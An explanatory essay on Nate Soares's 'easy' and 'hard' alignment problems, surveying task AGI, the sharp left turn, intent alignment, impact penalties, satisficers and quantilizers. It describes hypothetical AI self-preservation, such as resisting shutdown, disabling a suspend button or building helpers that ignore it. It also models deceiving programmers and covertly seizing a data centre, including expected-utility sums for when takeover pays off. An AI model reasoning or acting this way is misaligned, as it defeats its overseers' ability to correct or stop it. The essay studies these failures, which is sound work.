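# The "hard" alignment problem: aiming AGI at open-ended, hard-to-formalise goals, and why it matters for the long-run future

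## What the "easy" and "hard" alignment problems are

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what people intend, and the research field that studies it. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, split the problem in two. His "easy" alignment problem is getting a very capable AI to do one particular job: stop other very capable AIs from spreading. His "hard" alignment problem is getting it to do any job people might choose, including vague and endless ones. Soares thinks humanity needs to solve the "easy" problem soon. He thinks it will eventually need to solve the "hard" one too, because he wants superintelligent help in working out what the future should look like.

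By AI he means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason and act across roughly the whole range of problems humans can. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's view, says that AI more capable than any human can't be ruled out within a year or two, and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade.

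An AI has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it picks its actions by the outcomes they lead to. The standard model comes from decision theory. Give each possible outcome *o* a number, its utility *U(o)*, which is higher the better the outcome serves the goal. For each action *a*, multiply the utility of every outcome by the probability that *a* leads to it, and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

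The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest sum. An explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, applies this to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, whose job is to fill a cauldron. Suppose a full cauldron has a utility of 1 and any other outcome has a utility of 0. If the broom thinks the cauldron is 99.9% likely to be full, its expected utility is 0.999. If it could raise that to 0.9999 by using every spare bucket in the castle to make sure, it would do so, because the formula has no term for "good enough". Whether capable AI will really behave like this is disputed, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah has said he doesn't find the usual argument for it compelling, but much of the older writing on alignment assumes this model.

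### Soares's two definitions

Soares's essay began as a shorter draft and some conversations, which his colleague Rob Bensinger combined and expanded. It mainly argues that humanity should build superintelligence at some point, which may surprise readers who know MIRI for its pessimism. Soares ranks a future controlled by AI with the wrong goals as the worst. A future run by a random alien species comes next, followed by one run by humans who never get superintelligence, though he is much less confident about their order. The best future is one where humans have a superintelligence that they have managed to aim at what they would ideally want. He defines the "easy" and "hard" alignment problems while explaining why anyone should want that future.

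He thinks alignment matters in the long run and is also urgent, because humanity is racing to build AGI. AGI is software, and it is hard to stop software from spreading. If the technology spreads much, he expects somebody's misaligned AGI to destroy humanity and everything it might have achieved. The most promising remedy he has heard of is to use one of the first AGIs to stop the spread, which requires people to be able to aim it at that single act. The "easy" problem is aiming AGI at a task that restricts proliferation at least until humanity gets its act together.

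He defines the "hard" problem as "aiming AGI at arbitrary tasks", including tasks that have much less of a natural end than stopping the spread of AGI and are much harder to define formally. It matters in the long run because "what should the future look like?" is a subtle and important question, and he is sure humanity will answer it better with reliable superintelligent cognition, meaning superintelligent reasoning whose answers people have good grounds to trust, including answers they can't check for themselves. Solving the "easy" problem would help restrict proliferation, and for him the main point of doing that is to give humanity as much time as it needs to solve the "hard" problem.

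"Arbitrary" here means that the method of aiming works for whatever task people choose. Some writers call much the same thing the "full" alignment problem, meaning the problem of using AGI safely for everything an operator could possibly want, rather than just for some ambitious, high-impact things with no terrible side effects. Solving it wouldn't oblige anyone to let a machine decide everything. Soares finds it entirely plausible that an aligned AGI would set up some guardrails and then pass many of the choices about the future back to people.

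Soares puts both names in quotation marks. The "easy" problem is easy only compared with the "hard" one. People in MIRI's circle have described the retreat from open-ended goals to limited tasks as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and Soares was pessimistic about humanity's odds of managing even that. The marks around "hard" matter because Soares does not think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. In another essay of the same year, he rejects that description and calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, of the kind humanity has solved before. He is pessimistic mostly because so few people work on the parts he considers central. On his plan, the "hard" problem also has no deadline, whereas the "easy" one has to be solved by about the time AGI is ready.

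### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The distinction between limited tasks and open-ended goals predates Soares's essay. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AI systems into what he called castes. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the scheme for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own authority to pursue goals that may be very long-term.

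Bostrom called the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one. He held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to control rather than in what they can ultimately do. He also didn't think it was obvious how the castes rank on safety, because a system that waits for commands also depends on whoever gives them. Grace adds that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since an AI that worked in an office and ran its own affairs would be one.

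Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, developed the genie under the name Task AGI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) described it as an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users identify. For example, it could paint all cars pink without turning its future light cone (roughly, everything it could ever affect) into pink-painted cars. The opposite is an autonomous AGI, Bostrom's sovereign. Building one on purpose means trusting it over its programmers in every conflict and giving up every off-switch except those it accepts voluntarily. Yudkowsky and his colleagues regard this as the hardest kind of AGI to align and a bad choice for a first attempt. A Task AGI might be safer because people can limit it and keep steering it. Yudkowsky still advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because people who start from tasks may dismiss problems too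 early.

The "easy" problem roughly corresponds to Task AGI and the "hard" one to sovereigns, but the match is not exact. Bostrom's castes depend on who steers the system, while Soares's problems depend on which goals people can aim it at. If a genie could safely take any order, including "work out what we would want if we had thought about it for longer", its makers would have solved the "hard" problem, but it would still be a genie. An autonomous system that only manufactures diamonds is a sovereign, though describing its goal requires no theory of value.

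### The "hard bits" are a different thing

Soares's own wording is the most likely source of confusion. In two further essays from 2022, he uses the "hard bits" of alignment to mean a difficulty he expects in aiming a powerful AGI at anything, not the "hard" problem.

Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that they keep working in a wider range of situations unlike those in training. He draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes to pass on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which served that purpose well enough at the time. Humans later became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares predicts a similar break in AI, the "sharp left turn", in which a system begins to work very well in domains far beyond its training but its good behaviour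 does not carry over.

His explanation is that all sorts of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so skill in one area carries over to many others. He sees no comparable force that draws a system's goals towards those its makers intended. For example, a team might train an AI, across many video games, to let certain characters remove it from play, and take this as proof that it will accept shutdown. Soares expects this behaviour to stop once the AI is capable enough to work out that being shut down would keep it from achieving its actual goals.

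This difficulty belongs to the "easy" problem as much as to the "hard" one. Soares's standard example is the small, finite task of getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and then do nothing else. In the second of these essays, he describes a limitless task that he thinks is simpler, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms in a regular lattice, a much simpler concept than a strawberry, and an AI that people never mean to stop doesn't have to accept correction. He still says that we have basically no idea how to build one that makes diamond. He ranks answering an operator's questions truthfully as far harder, since any definition of truthfulness must account for what the operator believes and which phrasings count as manipulative. If this ranking is right, much of the extra difficulty of the "hard" problem must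 come from goals that resist definition, because open-endedness alone can't explain it.

It is unclear how well supported the sharp left turn is, because Soares says he is summarising his position rather than fully arguing for it, and human evolution is a single case. One objection, which he attributes to an admittedly straw version of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah, is that natural selection never tried to make apes care about genetic fitness, whereas engineers can look for bad goals during training and correct them. The researcher Vivek Hebbar also objected, in conversation, that every step of training teaches a system something about what its trainers value, as well as how to get it. Soares answers that much of the growth in ability will come from outside training, just as a huge number of modern human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If training turns out to supply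 most of the gains, Hebbar's objection stands.

### Aiming, and choosing where to aim

People who first hear about alignment often ask whose values the machine should have. Soares thinks that deciding where to aim an AGI is easier than figuring out how to aim one at all, and he reports that this regularly surprises people.

Soares's reason is that nobody has to write down the answer. He agrees that trying to specify the nature of goodness by hand is doomed, but thinks people could specify a process for finding out what humans value, and aim the AGI at whatever the process arrives at. A sceptic may reply that choosing the process is also a moral choice, since somebody has to decide whose values go into it and with what weight. Even if that choice is simple, the proposal replaces a moral question with a hard technical one, because "what this process would conclude" is about as hard to formalise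 as a goal can be. Soares agrees that it is prohibitively difficult as a goal for humanity's first AGI. He recommends giving the first systems simple, limited goals, using them to end the period of acute danger, and then leaving the future to some process that can reliably do the rest. On this view, one reason to solve the "hard" problem is to find out where to aim.

### A system that tries to do what its operator wants

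Some researchers use "alignment" for something narrower than either of Soares's problems. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He has also called this "intent alignment", for example on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the operator wanted and thought that was apples. Christiano left out the separate problem of finding out what the operator wants, partly because he thought it contained many questions that were less urgent and would need quite different techniques.

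Shah praised the definition in the comments for dividing the work into motivation (does the AI try to help?) and competence (does it succeed?). Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, agreed that the division could be useful but objected that it moves problems he considers crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they sound less important. His two examples were helping people to understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also worried that a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement can develop, or offer them pleasures they can't resist. It might sincerely try to help with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

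Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't implicitly settle priorities, and he took back his remark about urgency. But he kept the definition because he wanted to be able to discuss these problems separately and compare their importance. Dai preferred a broad usage, in which alignment covers everything needed for advanced AI to have good outcomes. Christiano thought this was far too broad because, on a plain reading, it would include even making an AI better at prediction.

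Part of the disagreement was about the word "wants" in Christiano's definition. Dai described an operator who misunderstands his own values and therefore asks for something harmful. An AI that complied would seem aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by the broad one. Christiano answered that he had meant "wants" in an idealised sense, closer to what the operator truly values than to what he would say he wants today.

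If "wants" refers to today's wishes, an AI could be perfectly aligned and still help its operators build a future they would regret. If it refers to idealised wishes, an aligned AI is at least looking for the right answer, but it may not find it. An AI that sincerely tried to work out what the future should look like, and got it wrong, would be aligned in the same sense as the apple-buyer. It would still fail Soares's standard, because he asks for cognition that is *reliable*. Some writers now distinguish "intent alignment" from "outcome alignment", and Soares's "hard" problem is about outcomes.

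Shah hoped that good motives would solve most of the problem. A well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai asked how it could tell which actions those are, since whether a loss is irreversible depends on what one values. For somebody who thinks the spread of life into space would be a disaster, every year not spent preventing it might be an irreversible loss. An AI that was only a little uncertain about values could avoid whatever looks irreversible on any plausible view, but Dai argued that under a lot of uncertainty almost any action qualifies. Shah was very pessimistic about the case in which the operators see no need to work out their values, because he doubted that an AI built to help them would then take up the question.

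## Bounded tasks, and why even these are hard to specify

A bounded task is a goal that a system can complete with limited effort, space and time, after which more effort adds nothing. Soares's "easy" problem depends on such tasks, because he wants to give one of the first AGIs a job with an end. Soares's slides for the talk *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* list the limits as space, time, effort and "fulfillability", meaning there is a point at which the goal is fully achieved.

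A goal can be limited in space and time and still have no point at which it is complete. Suppose Mickey Mouse's broom has one room and one hour to work in, and earns a point for every bucket it pours. Its task is never complete, because another bucket is always worth another point. If it instead earns one point for a full cauldron and nothing for extra water, there is at least a state in which its work is done.

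Soares wants the limits to apply to every part of the system as well as to its overall goal. An AI that has to fill one cauldron might contain a subprocess that frees up as much computer memory as possible, a goal with no natural end. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) warned that if people can't tell whether such a subprocess is itself a resourceful optimiser, it may not matter how safe the overall goal is.

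### Four reasons to prefer a limited task

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why a Task AGI might be safer than a sovereign. A safe way of doing one task may be simpler to describe than everything people value. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work. Its makers can limit its powers, since a limited job shouldn't need unlimited ability. And the task ends. (Against this, an obedient AI is a standing temptation to whoever gives the orders.)

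His test of simplicity is an AGI that people can safely ask to just paint all the cars on Earth pink. It shouldn't paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car. It shouldn't save money by using white paint that looks pink under pink light. It also shouldn't use poisonous paint or run over people who stand between it and a car. This requires far less than a full theory of what is good, so the advantage seems real. But the list of things to avoid has no obvious end, and most of its items come from human values, which the limited task was supposed to let people leave out.

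Much smaller systems can also learn the wrong task. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page relayed a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter believed that the team fixed this by adding the positions of the robot's joints to the system's input.

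The same commenter thought that researchers should leave nearly all of these problems to machine learning. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them as it learns everything else. On this view, the difficulty of each problem is an empirical question, and hand-written solutions have a poor record in AI. The reply was that the evidence may come too late. Optimists can respond to misbehaviour in simple systems by saying that smarter ones won't misbehave, and pessimists can respond to good behaviour by saying that nobody has tested the case that matters. I don't think either side can settle this by argument, but the reply explains why Yudkowsky wants to understand the problems in advance.

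Asking questions only helps if the AI notices that there is something to ask. In Yudkowsky's example, a system learns to spot camouflaged tanks from photographs, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all fit the data, and "bright pictures" is the simplest. A system that settles on the simplest explanation is left with no uncertainty to ask its users about. Yudkowsky wants a system that notices when several fairly simple concepts fit and asks which one people meant, but how to build it is one of his open problems.

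Limiting an AI's powers is also harder than it sounds. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky points out that a general intelligence uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, so its makers can't simply weaken one ability and leave the other intact. More power is also useful for almost any goal, so the incentive to acquire it arises throughout the system, and its makers would have to remove it everywhere. The advantage of a limited AI is that it need never search for certain plans, which is better than having it search and hoping that it rejects the bad ones.

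That leaves the claim that the task ends, which the cauldron was meant to test.

### The cauldron in numbers

Yudkowsky used the broom, with its utility of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, in a talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Suppose that filling the cauldron and stopping leaves a 99.9% chance that it is full when Mickey needs it, since it might leak or somebody might knock it over. Suppose that filling it and then guarding it raises the chance to 99.999%. The expected utilities are:

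EU(fill and stop) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

EU(fill and guard) = 0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 0 = 0.99999

Guarding the cauldron scores 0.00099 higher, and any margin is enough for a maximiser, so the broom guards it. The broom can then pursue the remaining 0.00001, perhaps with a second guard or a spare cauldron. A perfectly rational agent is never certain of anything, so the probability never reaches 1 and there is always something left to gain. Yudkowsky imagined that a broom with galactic-scale technology would therefore dump enormous volumes of water on the cauldron.

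The utility can't exceed 1 and the goal concerns a single cauldron, but the broom's effort is unbounded because it maximises the *probability* of success. As Soares puts it, the goal looked task-like, but maximising its expected value made it open-ended. This happens as long as the broom keeps looking for better actions while it has resources to spare, even if it never finds the best one.

An obvious response is to penalise the broom for effort. If the penalty for a night of guarding is 0.001, guarding scores 0.99899 and the broom stops, but only by a margin of 0.00001. If the cauldron were slightly leakier, so that stopping scored 0.998, the broom would go back to guarding. The penalty also covers only effort, so a quick method that wrecks the workshop would score higher than a slow and careful one.

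The broom's utility function can leave out outcomes that matter much more than what the broom gains. In Soares's slides, the human's utility function also assigns 1 to a full cauldron, but it subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if somebody gets killed, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. If guarding the cauldron had a one in 100,000 chance of killing an intruder, the human's function would count an expected loss of 10, about ten thousand times the 0.00099 that guarding gains, while the broom's would not count the risk at all. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values.

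All of this assumes the AI is a maximiser. Current systems usually stop when they've done what they were asked, though they sometimes exceed their instructions, and it isn't obvious that a more capable system must be a maximiser either. The example shows that a limited goal doesn't by itself limit behaviour, so something else in the design has to make the system stop.

### Why a shutdown button doesn't settle it

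People could try to shut the broom down themselves. But that would make a full cauldron less likely, so a capable enough broom has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by making copies of itself.

Yudkowsky's talk goes through several attempts to build in a suspend button. In the simplest, pressing the button changes the broom's goal. The broom gets 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely when the button is on. This gives it an incentive to influence which goal is active. If suspending itself is easier, with an expected score of 0.99999 against 0.999 for filling the cauldron, it will try to get Mickey to press the button. If suspension looks harder, it will try to stop him. Soares adds that "suspended" is itself hard to define, since a broom might formally shut down while a helper it had built carried on pouring.

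The next attempt makes the broom indifferent by adding a correction, θ, to its utility whenever the button is on:

θ = (best expected utility from filling) − (best expected utility from suspending)

With the numbers above, θ is 0.999 − 0.99999 = −0.00099. The broom now expects 0.999 whether or not Mickey presses the button, so it has no reason to influence him. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, because if it disconnects the button, the correction changes to cancel out the loss. The broom is mathematically equivalent to one that gives the button zero chance of being pressed. It could delete the code that responds to the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignore the button.

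Another proposal is to choose a plan that is best given the probability of a button press that results from following that plan. Often no such plan exists. An amended version of the proposal does have solutions, but they are strange. Soares wanted a method that would let operators switch the AI between the goals, give the AI no incentive to control the switch, and give it an incentive to avoid breaking the switch by accident. As of 2017, he and his colleagues had not found a method that did all three.

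### Impact penalties

Another approach is to penalise side effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains the hope behind it. A list of everything an AI mustn't damage would be long, and would depend on human values at every point. "Don't change much" sounds simpler. If an AI avoided all large side effects, it would avoid the large bad ones too. The broom's utility becomes:

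U = 1 − Impact, if the cauldron is full

U = 0 − Impact, if the cauldron is empty

Suppose filling the cauldron has an impact of 0.01 and guarding it adds 0.05. Stopping is now worth 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 and guarding is worth 0.99999 − 0.06 = 0.93999, so the broom stops. The penalty works if somebody can specify how to measure impact.

One idea is to count how many things an action affects. But every movement affects everything within its reach, if only by gravity. Yudkowsky estimated that his hand was accelerating the Moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. The count is therefore the same for every action. If that makes the penalty 0.5 each time, stopping is worth 0.499 and guarding 0.49999, so the broom guards the cauldron again. Worse, the measure may work in testing, because a simple AI that knows nothing about gravity would see most of the world as untouched by its actions.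 The penalty would stop working only once the AI had learned more physics.

A better measure would look at how much things change. Pick a "do nothing" action, ∅, and compare the value of each variable *x* after action *a* with the value it would have had after ∅:

Impact(a) = Σ |x(a) − x(∅)|

Comparing the world with how it would have been had the AI done nothing mostly avoids counting changes the AI didn't cause, such as the Moon's movement, but it creates other problems. An AI told to cure cancer with the least impact would have a reason to kill the patients in some other way, because that would keep the death rate where it would have been. Weather is chaotic, so any action leaves the air molecules in completely different places a year later, and the AI could then arrange them to suit itself without adding to its measured impact. It might also work hard to make the world look as though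 it had done nothing. Arbital's extreme case is an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything in the state it would have had anyway.

People could exempt the consequences they want, such as patients surviving, from an impact measure, but those consequences are hard to specify. If everything that follows from a car being pink is exempt, then so is whatever happens when self-replicating pink nanomachines spread from the car. According to Arbital's entry, the difference between people noticing their cars and nanomachines consuming their neighbours is mostly that we are fine with the first. If the measure has to include that judgement, it isn't simpler than human values after all. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed another gap. If two AIs are each ready to take over when the other fails, each can reason that the job would get done without it, and so count its own impact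 as almost nothing.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* instead proposes penalising changes in the AI's ability to achieve other goals. Turning the planet into paperclips would be penalised far more than making one paperclip, which leaves the AI able to do nearly everything it could do before. This avoids the need to list particles or objects, but it isn't clear that such an agent could do anything useful. If every action apart from a few familiar ones makes people slightly more likely to switch the AI off, and so reduces its ability to achieve other goals, a strict penalty would rule out all but those few.

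Impact penalties cause the most trouble for the jobs that matter most. An AGI that successfully stopped the spread of other AGI would have an enormous impact, because it would change the whole future. A light penalty wouldn't restrain it much, and a heavy one would lead it either not to do the job or to do it in a way that was likely to fail. Measuring impact might still help with oversight. If a measure could reliably identify every large effect of a plan, the AI could show the list to its operators and let them decide.

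### Satisficing

An AI with an impact penalty still maximises, so it pushes its impact as low as it can, which is how it ends up holding galaxies in place. Yudkowsky distinguishes low impact from "mild optimisation", where the AI has little impact while painting the car, sees that this is going pretty well, and stops.

The simplest mild optimiser is a satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, and filling the cauldron and then stopping has an expected utility of 0.999, the broom doesn't need to guard anything. But flooding the castle also meets the threshold, as does standing guard, and the rule doesn't determine which acceptable action the broom takes.

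A satisficer could reach its threshold by building a maximiser to do the work, or by rewriting itself as one, and its goal rules out neither. Yudkowsky describes this by saying that satisficing isn't reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that reasons this way may approve of replacing itself with one that doesn't. Its makers could prevent that by forbidding it to build or modify any other system, but this would also rule out many of the things people would want an AGI for. Even when a satisficer behaves as hoped, it settles for a good result rather than the best one. That loss is small when the task is filling a cauldron, but it could be large when the task is developing a cancer treatment.

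*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents a later, similar research programme and argues that the field should put much more effort into AGI that doesn't maximise any objective.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a more precise kind of mild optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, written γ. This might be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. A quantilizer works as follows:

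1. Rank the actions in γ by expected utility.
2. Keep the best fraction *q* of them, measured by their probability under γ.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As *q* approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that can only choose from things the human might do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked the apples, whereas a search for an extreme apple might find the rotten one.

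Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability means that each surviving action becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, while every other action drops to zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has a definition that also deals with ties.) So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*:

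Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/*q* times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harms are.

Suppose a careful person might fill the cauldron in 1,000 equally likely ways. One is to leave the water running, which floods the workshop and does 500 coins of damage. The person's expected harm is 500/1,000, or half a coin. This method is also nearly certain to fill the cauldron, so suppose it ranks first. A maximiser picks it every time and does 500 coins of damage. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 methods, so it floods the workshop one time in 100. Its expected harm is 5 coins,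 ten times the person's, which is the most the bound allows.

Quantilizing also partly solves the problem that a satisficer might build a maximiser. People almost never respond to a request for a full cauldron by building a superintelligent maximiser, so that action has a tiny probability under γ, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/*q*.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more utility for the same guarantee. Ryan Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* explains why the obvious alternatives fail. A system that maximises a weighted mix of "score highly" and "act like a human" tends to settle on a single action. If that action contains the hidden harm, the system does it every time. A quantilizer spreads its choices across many actions, so no single mistake in the utility function can determine all of them.

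### What a quantilizer gives up

Even in the cauldron example, the guarantee allows expected harm to rise from half a coin under imitation to 5 coins at *q* = 0.1, so quantilizing is only clearly worthwhile if the better methods are worth at least 4.5 coins more on average. Carey concludes that quantilizing beats imitation when there are actions that people take fairly often and that work much better than the rest. Otherwise, it is better to copy the human.

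The proof also assumes that benefits can't offset harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered the case where the part of the true value that the utility function leaves out can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative. Suppose one human action in a thousand accidentally saves a million lives and another accidentally costs a million. On average the human does no harm. But the tenth of actions that the utility function ranks highest might include the harmful action and leave out the beneficial one, and then the quantilizer's expected harm is 10,000 lives. In this setting only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey thinks this setting is the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have effects across the whole future. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to bounded tasks than to open-ended goals,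 and he left open whether it would suit any of the really important tasks.

He also tried the method on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to move forward without falling over. In another, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, though the designer wanted it to reach the finishing line. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between bumpers and nudging the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than it did. One quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also substantially beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car and pinball games. Pinball was the only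 game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true of ordinary reinforcement learning but overstates the results against imitation.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. If a disaster takes three unusual steps and the AI quantilizes each one separately with *q* = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, and the whole sequence a thousand times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but then people need a distribution over plans that they trust. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and I don't know of a good general answer. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, but it is only safe for the kinds of thing humans already do.

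*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of the whole family. It accepts the intuition that an AI has to optimise harder to find a way of cheating than to find the intended behaviour. But it argues that optimising less hard restricts all of the AI's plans and actions, and that the gain in safety probably wouldn't justify the loss of usefulness. It presents short planning horizons as more promising, because training that never rewards an AI for results beyond a certain point gives it no incentive to develop elaborate schemes. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training, combined with approval from an overseer, avoided multi-step cheating by language-model agents.

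### Two strawberries

A person could easily fill the cauldron with a bucket, but the bounded tasks that matter for Soares's plan are ones people can't do. Yudkowsky designed his strawberry task to be one of these. The AI has to produce two strawberries that match cell for cell and then do nothing else.

Each part of the request tests something different. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI must be able to invent technology far beyond ours. If the AI produces the pair of strawberries, its makers have managed to direct that ability at a target they chose. If it then stops, they have also managed to limit it. Soares said in 2017 that, however large a computer he had, he couldn't build a smarter-than-human AI that did even the simpler job of putting one strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He blamed confusion about how to align an AI even in principle.

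The repairs look weakest on tasks like copying the strawberry. An impact penalty has to permit a technological revolution and the matter and energy it uses, while forbidding everything else the new technology could do. A satisficer can succeed by building a maximiser. A quantilizer that samples from human behaviour has almost no workable plans to choose from. If only one in a trillion of the plans a person might try would copy the strawberry, *q* has to be about one in a trillion for the quantilizer to be likely to succeed, and the bound on its expected harm is then a trillion times the person's expected harm. Even if the person had only a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, that bound would not rule out certain disaster.

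Some people find the strawberry example unhelpful. Copying a strawberry requires materials, energy and a great deal of research, so it is unclear what "nothing else" rules out. It may also be the wrong test of a good AI, because nearly two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them probably wouldn't make a strawberry and then do nothing to help. If so, the strawberry task could be harder than the task humanity needs an AGI to do, and failing it wouldn't prove that the "easy" problem is hopeless. But an AGI that prevented the spread of other AGI would also need abilities that nobody has, and its makers would still need it to stop afterwards.

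## What makes a goal open-ended, arbitrary or hard to formalise

The strawberry task can be finished, but Soares's "hard" problem also covers goals that can't. His definition combines three ideas that are easy to confuse. A goal is open-ended if more effort and resources can always advance it. A goal is hard to formalise if nobody can write a definition or test of it that stays correct when a capable system optimises for it. "Arbitrary" describes the method of aiming, which has to work for any goal, rather than the goal.

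Four examples show that a goal can be open-ended without being hard to formalise, and the other way round.

| Goal | Does more effort always help? | Can anyone write a test that survives optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | No | Yes |
| Fill the universe with diamond | Yes | Apparently |
| Draft a fair constitution | No | No |
| Make the long-run future go well | Yes | No |

The search for a formal proof ends once it finds a correct one, which software can check line by line. If the statement has no proof, the search may never end unless the user sets a time limit. Filling the universe with diamond is open-ended because there is always more matter to convert, but the definition of diamond fits in one sentence.

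Drafting a constitution has a clear end point, but it is hard to define what makes a constitution fair. A checklist might include equal votes, independent courts and a bill of rights. It could work well for judging drafts by people who were trying to be fair. But a system that optimised for the checklist itself could satisfy every item with a text that in practice gave all the power to whoever kept the electoral roll. A good long-run future is also hard to define, and the task of shaping it has no end point.

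Engineers can already reward an AI for proofs that a checker accepts, but that method does not work for the constitution. To solve the "hard" problem, they would need a method that works for all four goals.

### Why open-ended goals give stronger reasons to gain power

Having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, a pattern alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky describes an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. It would try to improve itself, control resources and keep its programmers convinced that it was friendly until it was nearly certain of winning. It wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, since they contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. Like the broom, it would also resist being shut down.

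The cauldron showed that even a bounded goal can supply reasons like these, but an open-ended goal usually makes them much stronger. Suppose an AI could take over a data centre with ten times its present computing power. If its operators notice, which has probability *p*, they will switch it off before it achieves anything. An AI that is looking for a proof has a 99% chance of finding it with the computers it has, and a 99.9% chance with the data centre:

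EU(carry on) = 0.99

EU(take over) = (1 − p) × 0.999

Taking over is better only if *p* is below about 0.9%. Now suppose the AI makes diamond, and could make 1 tonne with its present computers or 10 tonnes with the data centre:

EU(carry on) = 1

EU(take over) = (1 − p) × 10

This AI should take over unless the operators are more than 90% likely to notice. If the resources would let it make a million times as much diamond, it should accept any risk of being noticed up to 99.9999%. An AI that has delivered its proof loses almost nothing when people switch it off, while the diamond-maker always loses the diamond it would have made next.

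The calculation assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, but a goal can be open-ended without this. If *r* units of resources are worth 1 − 1/r, more always helps, but going from 1,000 units to 2,000 adds only 0.0005. A gain that small would justify a risk of about 0.05%, less than the theorem-prover would accept. So how quickly returns diminish can matter more than whether they reach zero.

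It also assumes that the AI judges its actions by their outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts objectives based on outcomes with objectives based on the actions themselves, such as imitating people. An imitator has no reason to seize a data centre unless the people it copies would do so. But much of what people hope superintelligence will do is work they don't know how to do themselves. They can't demonstrate a cure for cancer, for example, so they would have to reward the AI for the outcome.

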